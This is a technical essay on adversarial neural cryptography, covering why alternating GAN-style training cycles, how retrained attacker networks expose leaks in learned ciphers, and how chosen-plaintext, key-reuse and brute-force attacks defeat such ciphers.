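After six rounds both numbers are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. Eve's score is never above zero at the end of a round, even when Alice is exposed to a new Eve. If Alice stopped at $y = -1$, for example, a new Eve could raise its score without limit by pushing $x$ further below zero. Alice is exposed in this way after four of every six rounds. Giving Eve two steps per round, the ratio that Abadi and Andersen used, shortens the cycle to four rounds but does not end it.

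Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras prove in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) that alternating steps cycle this way in all games of this product form, including those where $x$ and $y$ are lists of numbers, provided the steps are not too large. If both players move at once, they spiral outwards instead.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in about the smallest GAN possible. All the real data sit at zero, the generator produces a single point, and the discriminator is a straight line with an adjustable slope. The slope pushes the generator's point towards zero, but it is steepest just as the point arrives, so the point overshoots and the same thing happens on the other side. In their experiments, alternating training circled the solution with no sign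 of converging. Their analysis covers any fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. Extra discriminator updates near the solution don't bring the two networks closer to it, and too many can drive them away.

Real networks are more complicated because training adjusts their weights, while the contest is between their outputs. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied games in which each player's parameters first pass through a smooth function, as they do in a network. They found cycles here too, along with false stopping points, where a player stops because its function has gone flat even though the game is unsolved. They regard reaching the true solution as largely a matter of lucky starting weights.

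Better training methods may not prevent cycling. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, analysed a broad family of methods, including schemes that give one player several updates for each of the other's. They constructed simple games in which all these methods can be drawn into a cycle that contains no stationary point (a point where both gradients are zero). Their theorems assume that step sizes shrink towards zero, whereas Abadi and Andersen kept the learning rate constant so that each network could keep responding to the others.

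Part of the trouble is that a game between Alice and Eve may have no stable solution. Suppose Eve chooses $x$ and Alice chooses $y$, both between 0 and 1, with Eve trying to make $(x-y)^2$ small and Alice trying to make it large. Eve does best by matching Alice's number, but Alice then does better by changing it, so no pair of choices satisfies both. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) use this example in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* and prove that even deciding whether a game has an approximate solution is NP-hard. No efficient general method therefore exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

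They then settle for a point where neither player can gain much by a *small* move. Such points always exist when the permitted moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method. Their proof needed rules that tied the two players' choices together. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed that condition and showed that the problem stays hard when each player's numbers range freely between 0 and 1. They connect the result to cycling, since gradient descent on a single loss has a quantity that each step improves and the two-player version does not.

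These theorems concern the hardest games of their kind, and nobody has shown that the cipher game is one of them. But they explain why freezing Alice helps. With Alice fixed, training Eve is an ordinary minimization problem, and gradient methods can efficiently find an approximate local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves much. That minimum may still be far from the best Eve, which is a good reason to train several new Eves from different random weights.

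Training has been shown to work in some games with more structure. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) shows that it works if the two players learn at suitably different speeds and the adversary's problem is concave, so that it has no false peaks. If Eve is a network with several layers, her problem is not guaranteed to be concave. For easier games, in which both players' problems are well behaved, *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) studies one of several modified methods that converge. *AltGDA Achieves Global $O(1/T)$ Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) concerns the average position over $T$ rounds, whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. In the toy game, too, $x$ and $y$ both average zero over a cycle. But Alice encrypts with the final weights, and the average is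 a poor guide to them.

GAN training has also become more reliable. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combines a revised loss with a penalty on steep slopes in the discriminator, and proves that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution. In a test on images of stacked digits, training diverged when the penalty covered only real images and was stable when it covered both real and fake ones. A cipher designer could try something similar, but it would work by restraining Eve, so the finished cipher would still need to be tested against an Eve without the restraint.

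### Five new Eves for each cipher

Abadi and Andersen ran the 16-bit game 20 times. Six runs failed, either because Bob's error never fell to 0.05 bits or because Eve's never rose above 7.3 of the 16 bits. In the other 14, Bob could read the messages and the co-trained Eve's error was within 0.7 bits of the 8 expected from guessing.

For each of these 14 ciphers, they retrained Eve from random weights five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. The best retrained Eve got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, depending on the cipher, with a mean of 6.1. So every cipher that had passed the original test leaked information. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because when Eve is guessing, its average error on a minibatch of 4096 random messages varies by only a few hundredths of a bit.

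Abadi and Andersen then counted a run as a success if the best retrained Eve got at least 6 bits wrong on average and Bob's error was at most 0.05. They call this definition somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the 20 runs met it. With minibatches of 512 instead of 4096, a third did. Results for 32-bit and 64-bit messages were similar, though success was somewhat more common at 64 bits.

These figures give a rough upper limit on Turing's factor, the amount by which a pass multiplies the odds that a cipher is secure. Of the working but leaky ciphers, 14 passed the original test and at most six failed, so at least 70% passed. Even if a secure cipher were certain to pass, the factor would be at most about 1.4, or 1.5 decibans.

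The retrained Eves did better partly because their target was fixed, but many of them also had more training steps than the co-trained Eve, and Abadi and Andersen kept the best of five. This hardly matters for judging the cipher, since an attacker can also train for longer, try again and keep what works. To isolate the lag, an experimenter could freeze Alice and continue training the existing Eve. Modesitt and colleagues did roughly this in their replication, giving Eve 50 more epochs (passes of training) after the main game. Eve often recovered a significant number of bits, and in one run she decrypted nearly 70% of the message. She gained nothing in only about one trial in six. These rates are not directly comparable with the original results, because the replication's networks converged less often and Alice and Bob had to train together briefly before Eve was introduced.

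GANs show an even larger gap. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy rose to practically 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images looked remarkably good. Memorization could explain part of this. Thanh-Tung and colleagues point out that a discriminator can perfectly separate two finite sets of samples even when both come from the same source. Eve can rely on memorization much less, because it trains on a constant supply of new random messages and keys, and what it learns works on messages it has not seen.

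Researchers use the same kind of post-hoc test when they train new classifiers to recover personal attributes that a network has learned to hide. Papers on learned encryption sometimes omit it. Kaaki and colleagues explicitly do not claim robustness against an attacker retrained on their final system. Their baseline schedule gives Eve one update in four. Their improved version adds a second opponent, a pair of small networks that estimate how strongly the signal Eve decodes depends on the unencrypted text features. These networks get ten updates per round, all on the same minibatch, but the encryptor also trains to lower their estimate. A low estimate at the end of training therefore needs the same check with newly trained networks.

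### From wrong bits to leaked bits

An attacker who gets 6.1 of 16 bits wrong may not sound very dangerous. Information theory gives a minimum for what the ciphertext must have leaked. It uses the binary entropy function

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which measures, in bits, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question when the guess is wrong with probability $p$. At $p = 1/2$ the uncertainty is one full bit, and at $p = 0$ it is zero.

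If Eve gets message bit $i$ wrong with probability $p_i$, at most $h(p_i)$ bits of uncertainty about it remain, so the ciphertext has given away at least $1 - h(p_i)$. The message bits are independent, so these amounts add up. Because of the shape of $h$, replacing the separate error rates by their average can only lower the total. An Eve that gets $e$ of $N$ bits wrong on average therefore proves that

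$$\text{bits leaked} \ge N\left[1 - h(e/N)\right]$$

Eve's outputs are real numbers, but treating each one as the probability of a 1 and choosing the bit at random accordingly gives the same average error.

| | Bits wrong out of 16 | Accuracy per bit | Minimum leak per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained Eve at the pass mark | 7.3 | 54.4% | 0.09 bits |
| Best retrained Eve, most resistant cipher | 6.97 | 56.4% | 0.19 bits |
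| Best retrained Eve, mean of 14 ciphers | 6.1 | 61.9% | 0.66 bits |
| Threshold for a successful run | 6 | 62.5% | 0.73 bits |
| Best retrained Eve, weakest cipher | 4.67 | 70.8% | 2.06 bits |

On average, the 14 ciphers leaked at least about 0.7 bits per message, and the weakest leaked at least about 2. The real leaks may be much larger. An Eve that learned four bits and guessed the other twelve would also get 6 wrong on average. The bound also misses any relation between bits that Eve doesn't use in its guesses, and it would be zero for Coutinho and colleagues' eight-bit cipher.

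A small edge grows when Alice sends the same message repeatedly, as a program might send the same password at every login. Suppose Alice encrypts it each time under a fresh key, and Eve guesses each bit correctly 62% of the time, with independent errors. Eve can collect the guesses and take a majority vote for each bit:

| Encryptions of the same message | Chance that the majority is right about a bit |
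|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 51 | 96% |
| 101 | 99% |

With 101 encryptions, Eve would have all 16 bits right nearly nine times out of ten. Even a co-trained Eve at the pass mark, with 54.4% accuracy, would reach 99% after about 700 encryptions. Against a one-time pad, her accuracy would stay at 50% however many encryptions she took a vote over. This is one reason cryptographers require an attacker's advantage to be negligible, not just small.

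The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly. Fresh keys make the errors on a given message independent, but 62% is an average over all messages and bit positions. Voting does not help the Eve that reads four bits perfectly and guesses the rest, and it lowers accuracy wherever Eve is wrong more than half the time. Abadi and Andersen do not report accuracy for individual bits, so we don't know how well voting would work against their ciphers.

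### The public-key version

Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. An additional network, trained together with Alice and Bob, turned Bob's secret key into a public key that both Alice and Eve received.

Most runs failed to produce a robust cipher. Often Alice and Bob appeared to have learned to communicate secretly, but after Eve was reset and retrained, it could decrypt the messages nearly as well as Bob. In those cases, the co-trained Eve's failure was almost no evidence that the cipher was secure.

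In one run, five retrained Eves in a row failed to read the messages. Abadi and Andersen were still sceptical, because their networks could not learn general versions of the arithmetic behind modern public-key ciphers. They thought the most likely explanation was accidental "security by obscurity", although they could not rule out a set of matrix operations that were hard to reverse. When they trained Alice and Bob further, Eve learned to decrypt the messages.

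That further training changed the cipher, so it did not show that the frozen version was weak. But an attacker who knew Alice's weights would not need to train a network. Alice uses no randomness, so each message has one ciphertext under a given public key. The attacker could encrypt every possible message with that key and look for a match, which takes at most 65,536 attempts for 16-bit messages.

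## Chosen messages and reused keys

Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so an attacker on the public-key version can try every possible message without help. Against a shared-key cipher, the attacker needs Alice, or a machine that holds her key, to encrypt messages for it. Abadi and Andersen's Eve never gets that help, however long it trains, and sees only one ciphertext per key. The standard definition of secure encryption lets the attacker choose many messages and see them encrypted under the same key.

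### The chosen-plaintext game

The definition takes the form of a game called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. For a shared-key cipher it goes as follows:

1. A referee draws a random key and keeps it for the whole game.
2. The attacker submits any messages it likes and receives their encryptions under that key.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, $M_0$ and $M_1$. The referee flips a fair coin and returns the encryption of one of them, called the challenge.
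4. The attacker may request more encryptions, including those of $M_0$ and $M_1$.
5. The attacker says which of the two messages the challenge came from.

The cipher is secure if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time attacker,

$$\Pr[\text{attacker is right}] \le \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size parameter, such as key length, and $\varepsilon(\lambda)$ is negligible. Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026), in *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning*, give the public-key form, in which the attacker holds the public key and does its own encrypting.

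A cipher is deterministic if the same message and key always give the same ciphertext, and stateless if it keeps no counter or other memory between messages. An attacker can win this game against any cipher with both properties after a single request. The attacker asks for the encryption of $M_0$, submits $M_0$ and $M_1$, and checks whether the challenge matches the ciphertext it already has. If so, the answer is $M_0$; otherwise it is $M_1$. The attacker is never wrong, because Bob could not decrypt reliably if both messages gave the same ciphertext. The attack needs no training and works just as well on a more complicated cipher.

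The output of Abadi and Andersen's Alice depends only on its weights, the message and the key. Because Alice is therefore deterministic and stateless, no training result can make the cipher secure in this game. Abadi and Andersen left out the randomness of probabilistic encryption and suggest it as further work. With that randomness, Alice would mix a fresh random string into each encryption, so two encryptions of the same message would differ and the comparison would fail.

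The attack is practical when Alice has few messages to choose from. An attacker who gets her machine to encrypt the vote Y once can recognize every later Y encrypted under the same key. Even an eavesdropper who makes no requests can see when Alice repeats a message.

### A smaller game with the same name

Coutinho and colleagues call their two-message training a chosen-plaintext attack, but their Eve sees only one ciphertext per key and cannot request others, so steps 2 and 4 are missing. The one-time pad is perfectly secure in this smaller game, and 58 of their 60 runs produced it. In the full game, where the key stays the same, a single request breaks it. The attacker requests the encryption of an all-zero message, receives the key, and decrypts the challenge with it. The 58 ciphers are therefore secure for only one message per key.

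Calderon and colleagues tested trained networks on established ciphers, and their results show how much the missing requests can matter. In one experiment, the networks received an unencrypted number and a number encrypted with plain RSA, a public-key cipher with no added randomness. The task was to determine whether the two numbers were the same. Someone with the public key could encrypt the unencrypted number, compare the results, and almost never be wrong. The networks were given only the pair and were right between 49.91% and 50.07% of the time, no better than guessing.

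Calderon and colleagues also construct a cipher whose published key doubles as its decryption key, so anyone can read its messages. But a network that sees only ciphertexts cannot distinguish them from those produced by AES, the standard block cipher, in a secure mode. The researchers conclude that their network attacker is strictly weaker than the one in the IND-CPA definition.

### Two messages under one key

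Suppose Alice uses the one-time pad but encrypts two messages, $M_1$ and $M_2$, with the same key. Eve XORs the ciphertexts and the key cancels:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (M_1 \oplus K) \oplus (M_2 \oplus K) = M_1 \oplus M_2$$

This is a ciphertext-only attack, so Eve needs no help from Alice. If the messages are votes, sent as the letters Y (01011001) and N (01001110), two ciphertexts XOR to 00000000 when the votes agree and to 00010111 when they differ. Eve can sort all the votes into two piles without the key, and can label both piles once it learns how one person voted. With longer texts, Eve can guess a word in one message, compute the text at the same position in the other, and check whether the result makes sense.

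An attacker who knows a single message can do even more damage. Since $C = M \oplus K$, the attacker can compute $K = M \oplus C$ and read everything else Alice encrypts with that key.

Keys can also repeat by accident. Abadi and Andersen's 16-bit keys are random, so in a set of about 300 messages at least two probably share a key. This is harmless for a one-time pad, because Eve cannot tell which two they are, and the secrecy proof already allows for such coincidences. Repeats are harmful when they are visible, as they were in WEP, an early standard for encrypting Wi-Fi. WEP joined a fixed secret key to a 24-bit number for each message to determine the mask it XORed with the message, and it sent the number unencrypted. If the numbers are random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 4,800 messages, and an eavesdropper can see exactly which messages share a mask.

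Reuse of this kind is also something that a trained network can detect, provided the key stays fixed while it learns. Calderon and colleagues tested AES in counter mode, which encrypts a counter to produce a new mask for each block of the message. They reset the counter at intervals so that masks repeated, and trained four networks to tell encryptions of an all-zero message from encryptions of random ones:

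| Counter reset after | Weakest network | Strongest network | Standard statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 encryptions | 82.24% | 99.88% | 49.97% |
| 10,000 encryptions | 53.80% | 98.16% | 50.03% |

The chi-squared test checks for uneven byte counts within a single ciphertext and finds none. The networks succeed because the all-zero message can produce only as many ciphertexts as there are masks, so the same ciphertexts recur. Abadi and Andersen's Eve could not have learned such a pattern because each new example uses a new random key. The weakest network's score at 10,000 also shows that an attacker with suitable access can still miss most of a leak because of the attacker's size or design.

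### Opening the eight-bit cipher with zeros

Coutinho and colleagues' eight-bit cipher, which they obtained by training against a ciphertext-only Eve, gives away three bits of every message under fresh keys. If Alice uses a key twice, it gives away everything. Each ciphertext bit is a message bit XORed with a mask, so if every message bit is zero, the ciphertext consists of the masks. With the earlier example key, 10110010, the attack goes like this:

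| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Attacker has 00000000 encrypted and receives the masks | 11110110 |
| Attacker intercepts a later ciphertext | 11101000 |
| XOR of the two | 00011110 |
| Swap positions 1 and 3, as the cipher does | 01001110, the letter N |

The message need not be zeros. Anyone who knows the cipher can work out the masks from any message and its ciphertext.

The masks reveal $k_0$ to $k_3$ and the XOR of the remaining four key bits, which leaves eight possible keys. All eight encrypt every message identically, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one Alice has. The cipher's 256 keys produce only 32 different sets of masks, so two messages encrypted under independently chosen keys have a 1 in 32 chance of sharing all their masks. Tyler and colleagues treat identical or similar ciphertexts under different keys as equivalent to key reuse, which disqualifies a cipher as a one-time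 pad.

Once the weights of CryptoNet, the one-layer network behind these ciphers, are rounded to whole numbers, every output bit is an XOR of some message bits and some key bits. The same attack therefore works on every cipher CryptoNet can learn in this form, so training against a better Eve could not have prevented it. An attacker who knows the weights can remove the message's contribution from any known ciphertext, which leaves the key's contribution. An attacker who doesn't know the weights needs nine chosen messages for an eight-bit cipher. The all-zero message gives the masks, and eight messages with a single 1 show which output bits each message bit affects.

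### Learning a cipher whose key stays fixed

With a fixed key, Bob's network in Abadi and Andersen's system is a function from ciphertexts to messages, so an attacker with enough ciphertext-message pairs can try to learn it by supervised training, even though the networks do not reduce to a few XORs. *Cryptanalysis and improvement of multimodal data encryption by machine-learning-based system* (2024) uses the term "cipher emulation" for attacks that imitate encryption or decryption without finding the key, and "key recovery" for attacks that find it.

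With 16-bit messages, the attacker doesn't need to learn anything. There are only 65,536 possible messages, so it can have each one encrypted, record the results in a codebook, and look up every later ciphertext. For 32-bit messages, the codebook has 4.3 billion entries, which would still fit on an ordinary disk. For 64-bit messages, it has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, which is too many to store. A codebook defeats any deterministic cipher whose messages are short enough, even an ideal one, so the attack works because of the message length and isn't evidence of how well the networks trained.

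For 64-bit messages the attacker needs a shortcut, and the network's small size may offer one. Alice, as Abadi and Andersen describe her, has roughly 16,400 weights in the 64-bit version. If the key is fixed, it contributes only 128 constants to the first layer, which leaves about 8,400 unknown numbers. Each chosen message gives the attacker 64 equations, one per real-valued output, so about 130 messages could be enough to determine the function. Solving those equations would be hard, and training a copy of the network would probably take many more messages. If the attacker also knows the weights, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, only the 64-bit key is unknown. The attacker could then search for it with the same gradient methods that trained Alice, adjusting a guessed key until the network reproduces the known ciphertexts.

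These attacks on Abadi and Andersen's networks are theoretical derivations. Neither Abadi and Andersen nor Coutinho and colleagues tried to break their ciphers under a reused key. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) gives a general reason to expect such attacks to work. Recovering a network's weights by choosing inputs and observing outputs resembles a chosen-plaintext attack, with the weights as the key. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that resist chosen-plaintext attacks, and neural network designers do not usually consider them.

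The nearest published test on a neural encoder comes from *NeuraCrypt* (2021), which proposes hiding medical images by passing them through a secret network with random weights. This network did not train against an adversary, but its secret is fixed, like Alice with a fixed key. The paper's security claim assumes that attackers have no matched pairs of images and encodings. To test what happens when they do, the researchers trained a copy of the encoder on pairs of chest X-rays and their encodings. The copy's error was 0.25 times that of a reference model, while attacks without pairs had errors of about 4.5 times the reference. The attack methods differed, so comparing these figures gives only an inexact measure of how much the pairs helped. The researchers still concluded that NeuraCrypt "cannot defend against plaintext attacks" and that its security depends on keeping pairs from attackers.

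Pairs help only if they share a pattern that the attacker can learn. The learning programs in *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* did no better than chance because a pseudorandom mask hid any such pattern, whereas the networks in the AES experiment succeeded because the masks repeated.

### Forged images

Xiong, Cai and colleagues, in *Towards Neural Network-based Communication System*, attacked a version of adversarial neural cryptography that sends images. Its networks have two fully connected layers and a key of 256 bits by default. In their scenario, many people's devices send measurements to one server, and every device has the same encoding network and key built in. A dishonest participant can therefore encode any image and see the ciphertext, which amounts to chosen-plaintext access.

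The attacker wants the server to receive a false image in place of another participant's. It encodes many images, trains a classifier to recognize an image's class from its ciphertext, and collects the ciphertexts for a target class, such as the digit 0. The simple version of the attack averages these ciphertexts and substitutes the average for the victim's ciphertext. A more elaborate version trains a GAN to generate new ciphertexts of the target class. Xiong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier assigned the server's decoded image to that class.

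| Images | Averaged ciphertext | Generated ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.50% | 97.39–99.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.30–93.41% | 87.05–89.97% |

The ranges cover ten target classes. On CIFAR100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, the averages were 52.20% and 45.67%. Averaging always produces the same forgery for a given class, so the 99.50% was not measured on many different forgeries. The generated ciphertexts are a better test because they decode to varied images.

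These figures are weaker evidence about the learned cipher than they seem. An attacker who can encode any image under the victim's key could encode a picture of a 0 and send that ciphertext unchanged, and the server would decode it as reliably as any legitimate message. The same substitution would work against AES if all participants shared a key and nothing checked where a ciphertext came from. The classifier is the more revealing part of the attack, because the cipher would fail to keep messages secret if the classifier could recognize the contents of intercepted ciphertexts, but Xiong and colleagues do not report its accuracy separately.

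Substituting a ciphertext violates integrity, the property that Bob can detect whether someone has changed a message. Abadi and Andersen explicitly aimed for secrecy and not integrity, and assumed an Eve that only listens, so the forgeries do not refute their claims. Even a one-time pad with a fresh key has perfect secrecy but no integrity. An attacker who XORs an encrypted vote with 00010111 turns Y into N and N into Y without learning which it was.

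### Does giving each user a key solve the problem?

Xiong and colleagues propose a new system in which the key is a separate input and every user has a different one. A dishonest participant can still run the encoding network, but only under its own key, $k'$, and not under the victim's key, $k$. They also change Eve's task. It now tries to tell ciphertexts made with $k$ from ciphertexts made with $k'$, while Alice and Bob train to make the two indistinguishable and to keep Bob's error low. When they repeated the attacks, the success rates fell sharply:

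| Images | Chance | Averaged ciphertext, original system | Averaged ciphertext, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 99.50% | 17.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 92.28% | 15.92% |
| CIFAR100 | 1% | 52.20% | 4.78% |

Separate keys are a sensible precaution, but the experiment doesn't test whether the cipher could withstand a chosen-plaintext attack, because the attacker no longer obtains encryptions under the key it is trying to defeat. The original networks might have done equally well if each participant had received a different key, but Xiong and colleagues do not report that comparison. The victim also continues to use $k$ for more than one message, so an attacker who learns what some of those messages were again has message-ciphertext pairs under the right key. The table shows only the old attack run again, not one designed for the new system.

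The paper's theorem states that an attacker can tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart with probability at most 50% once training has converged with the best possible Alice. The proof assumes most of what needs to be proved, namely that Alice can make the two distributions match and that training achieves this. Alternating training often fails to reach a point where they match.

Even if training did achieve this property, it would not amount to secrecy. If Alice ignored the key and sent the image as it is, ciphertexts under $k$ and $k'$ would look exactly alike, Bob would make no errors, and the training loss would be at its minimum. The loss did not require the trained networks to use the key, but the low forgery rates show that they did. Otherwise, the server would have readily accepted ciphertexts made with $k'$.

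A standard defense against the forgeries is a message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key that lets the receiver detect changes. Alice could compute the tag from the ciphertext, which a digital channel can deliver exactly, and Bob could reject an altered ciphertext before decoding it. Each participant would need a separate tag key, or the dishonest one could produce valid tags too. Xiong and colleagues argue that a code would not work here because Bob's decoded image differs slightly from the original, but this objection applies only to a tag computed from the image.

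### The price of fresh keys

Abadi and Andersen can reasonably dismiss any attack that relies on a repeated key, because they assumed from the start that each message would have a fresh key. Reusing a key also makes the one-time pad insecure, and nobody considers the one-time pad a bad cipher for that reason.

But this rule requires a lot of key material. In the experiments, the key is as long as the message, so before Alice can send a gigabyte, she and Bob must already share a gigabyte of secret random bits, which they can never use again. Shannon's theorem makes this unavoidable for perfect secrecy. Most practical systems therefore protect only against attackers with limited computing power, which lets them encrypt large amounts of data under one short key. IND-CPA describes the protection such a key has to provide.

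Alice and Bob could instead stretch a short secret seed into a long series of keys with a standard pseudorandom generator, a step that Abadi and Andersen deliberately left out. The security would then come from the generator. XORing its output with the message would already give a good cipher, and using that output as keys for Alice's network instead could only add the network's leaks.

Training with a new key for every example also means that Alice and Bob are not penalized for learning a cipher that becomes insecure when a key is reused. To penalize this weakness, an experimenter would have to use each key for several messages, give Eve some of the resulting message-ciphertext pairs, and give Alice random bits, without which she and Bob could not win the game.

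## Attackers of a different kind from the one trained against

An attacker can succeed where Eve fails even without the extra access that comes from choosing messages or waiting for a repeated key. The attacker may need only one ciphertext under a fresh key and a copy of the trained weights, which Kerckhoffs's principle assumes every attacker has. Eve is a small network that learns through many slight improvements. Codebreakers also count how often values occur, solve equations and try every possibility. These methods can find leaks that a network of Eve's design misses, even when it trains against a frozen cipher with a loss that rewards finding them.

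### A leak that gradient training misses

Suppose Alice encrypts 64-bit messages as follows. She encrypts message bits $p_1$ to $p_{63}$ with a one-time pad, which gives ciphertext bits $c_1$ to $c_{63}$. She hides $p_0$ without using the key at all:

$$c_0 = p_0 \oplus c_1 \oplus c_2 \oplus \dots \oplus c_{31}$$

Anyone can recover $p_0$ by XORing $c_0$ through $c_{31}$. Doing so would lower Eve's loss, since its average error would fall from 32 bits to 31.5. But Eve is unlikely to find the rule by gradual improvement. Any wrong selection of bits, even one with 31 of the correct 32, gives the right answer exactly half the time. Getting closer to the right selection brings no gain, and there are $2^{64}$ selections. Eve's design makes the task harder, because each output depends on only a few of the values its first layer computes.

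Algebra solves the problem almost instantly. The attacker assigns each of the 64 ciphertext bits an unknown that equals 1 if the bit is in the XOR and 0 if it isn't. Each ciphertext with a known message gives one equation. About 80 equations are almost certainly enough to determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves them in a few hundred thousand bit operations. The attacker can produce these message-ciphertext pairs by running a copy of Alice with invented keys. Eve already receives thousands of such pairs in every minibatch, so it lacks only the algebraic method.

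Algebraic attacks can also miss weaknesses. If the rule held for only 90% of messages, some of the equations would be false and plain elimination would fail. Neural networks often handle such approximate patterns better, which is a good reason to try several kinds of attacker.

### Trying every message and key

Trying every key fails against a one-time pad because many message-key pairs produce the same ciphertext. With 16-bit messages and keys, there are $2^{32}$ pairs but only $2^{16}$ ciphertexts, so each ciphertext matches 65,536 pairs, one for every message.

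The ciphertexts in *Learning to protect communications with adversarial neural cryptography* have room for far more variety, because they consist of floating-point numbers instead of bits. In the common 32-bit format, each of Alice's 16 outputs can take about two billion values between −1 and 1. Suppose that no two message-key pairs give exactly the same 16 numbers. An attacker with Alice's weights could then proceed as follows:

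1. Run Alice on every message under every key, which takes $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, encryptions.
2. Store each ciphertext next to its message, in a table of about 280 gigabytes.
3. Look up each intercepted ciphertext and read off the message.

Every lookup would return the right message, even though each message has a fresh key. An attacker who wanted only one message could skip the table and search until a ciphertext matched. The full search would take about 72 minutes at a million encryptions per second. Eve, and every retrained Eve, could still get half the bits wrong.

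The training does not rule out this attack, though it has not been reported. The loss includes Bob's error and Eve's error, but no term that pushes different message-key pairs towards the same ciphertext. Abadi and Andersen inspected the ciphertexts from one run and found that the values were often not clean bits, which makes it plausible that different pairs produce different ciphertexts. Someone would still have to check this for each trained network, since some outputs may settle at exactly −1 or 1.

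The attack doesn't need anything like the full precision of the numbers. The table below assumes that Alice's outputs behave like random values and that the attacker sees them rounded:

| Bits kept per output | Possible ciphertexts | Other message-key pairs expected to fit a given ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{16}$ | 65,536 |
| 2 | $2^{32}$ | 1 |
| 3 | $2^{48}$ | 1/65,536 |

Three bits per output would usually be enough to identify the message, but real outputs that bunch together would require more bits. If Alice sent only one bit per output, the attacker could narrow the message down but not read it. With ciphertexts assigned at random, the attacker could rule out about 37% of messages because no key would fit them.

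For 32-bit messages, the search covers $2^{64}$ pairs and would take one machine 585 years at a billion encryptions per second. For 64-bit messages, it is infeasible. But if the ciphertexts were all different, each would still determine its message. Secrecy would then depend on how hard the message is to find, and the training game measures that difficulty only for Eve.

### Borrowing Bob's network

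An attacker can copy Bob as well as Alice. In *Neural Networks Meet Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, Bob generates a key pair on a standard elliptic curve. Alice's network encrypts with the public key, Bob's network decrypts with the private key, and Eve's network receives the public key. With equal training, Bob recovered at least 99.92% of the bits on every curve, while Eve recovered 51% to 56%.

Bob's private key can help only if his network relates it to the public key that Alice used. That relation is a long calculation on numbers of 224 to 521 bits, which small networks are unlikely to have learned in the 2,500 iterations reported. If they didn't, Bob's network must be decrypting without any secret that Eve lacks. An attacker with Bob's weights might then be able to enter any private key and read the message. This is an inference, but an experimenter could test it in minutes by giving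 Bob's network the wrong private keys. If the network still decrypts the messages, the private key is not protecting them.

### Do ciphertexts have to look random?

Cryptographers have also examined learned ciphers with statistics. Zhang, James and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Encryption Schemes Based on the Neural Networks*, studied the basic statistical behaviour of Abadi and Andersen's scheme and extended the scheme to face a much stronger adversary. Four of the five authors returned to the subject in Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Security analysis and new models on the intelligent symmetric key encryption*.

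The usual tools for this are general tests of randomness. A chi-squared test counts how often each value occurs and compares the counts with those expected if all values were equally likely:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits real-valued outputs like Alice's. It finds the largest gap, across all values, between the share of outputs below a value and the share expected below it. A test suite from NIST, the US standards agency, checks long strings of bits for other patterns, such as overly long runs of the same bit.

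A cipher can fail all these tests and still be perfectly secret. Suppose Alice encrypts with a one-time pad and then writes every 0 as the letter A and every 1 as B. The result looks nothing like random bytes, but anyone can do this rewriting without the key, so it reveals nothing about the message. Alice's real-valued outputs might also fail just because they cluster near −1 and 1. The two-message test is more relevant because it compares ciphertexts of different messages with each other instead of with random numbers.

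Passing randomness tests is even weaker evidence of security when the messages are random. Coutinho and colleagues' eight-bit cipher then produces perfectly uniform ciphertexts and would pass every such test, although it leaks three bits per message. Unencrypted random messages would also pass.

The result changes if Alice encrypts the same message repeatedly under fresh keys. In a sample of 2,560 such ciphertexts from the eight-bit cipher, the 32 values that the message can produce would occur about 80 times each, and the other 224 would never occur. Counting the values would expose the leak that Eve missed, giving a chi-squared statistic of about 17,900, compared with about 255 for uniform ciphertexts.

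Calderon and colleagues compared trained networks with a fixed chi-squared rule, and their results on RC4, the cipher used in WEP, show that neither kind of attacker can replace the other. In one task, the attacker had to tell encryptions of zeros from encryptions of random messages. In the other, it received a ciphertext and a possible message and had to decide whether they matched. One byte of RC4's output is zero about twice as often as it should be, and an attacker who made perfect use of this bias alone would be right about 50.2% of the time.

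| Task | Four networks | Chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or random message | 50.12–50.16% | 50.00% |
| Does the message match? | 50.04–50.06% | 50.19% |

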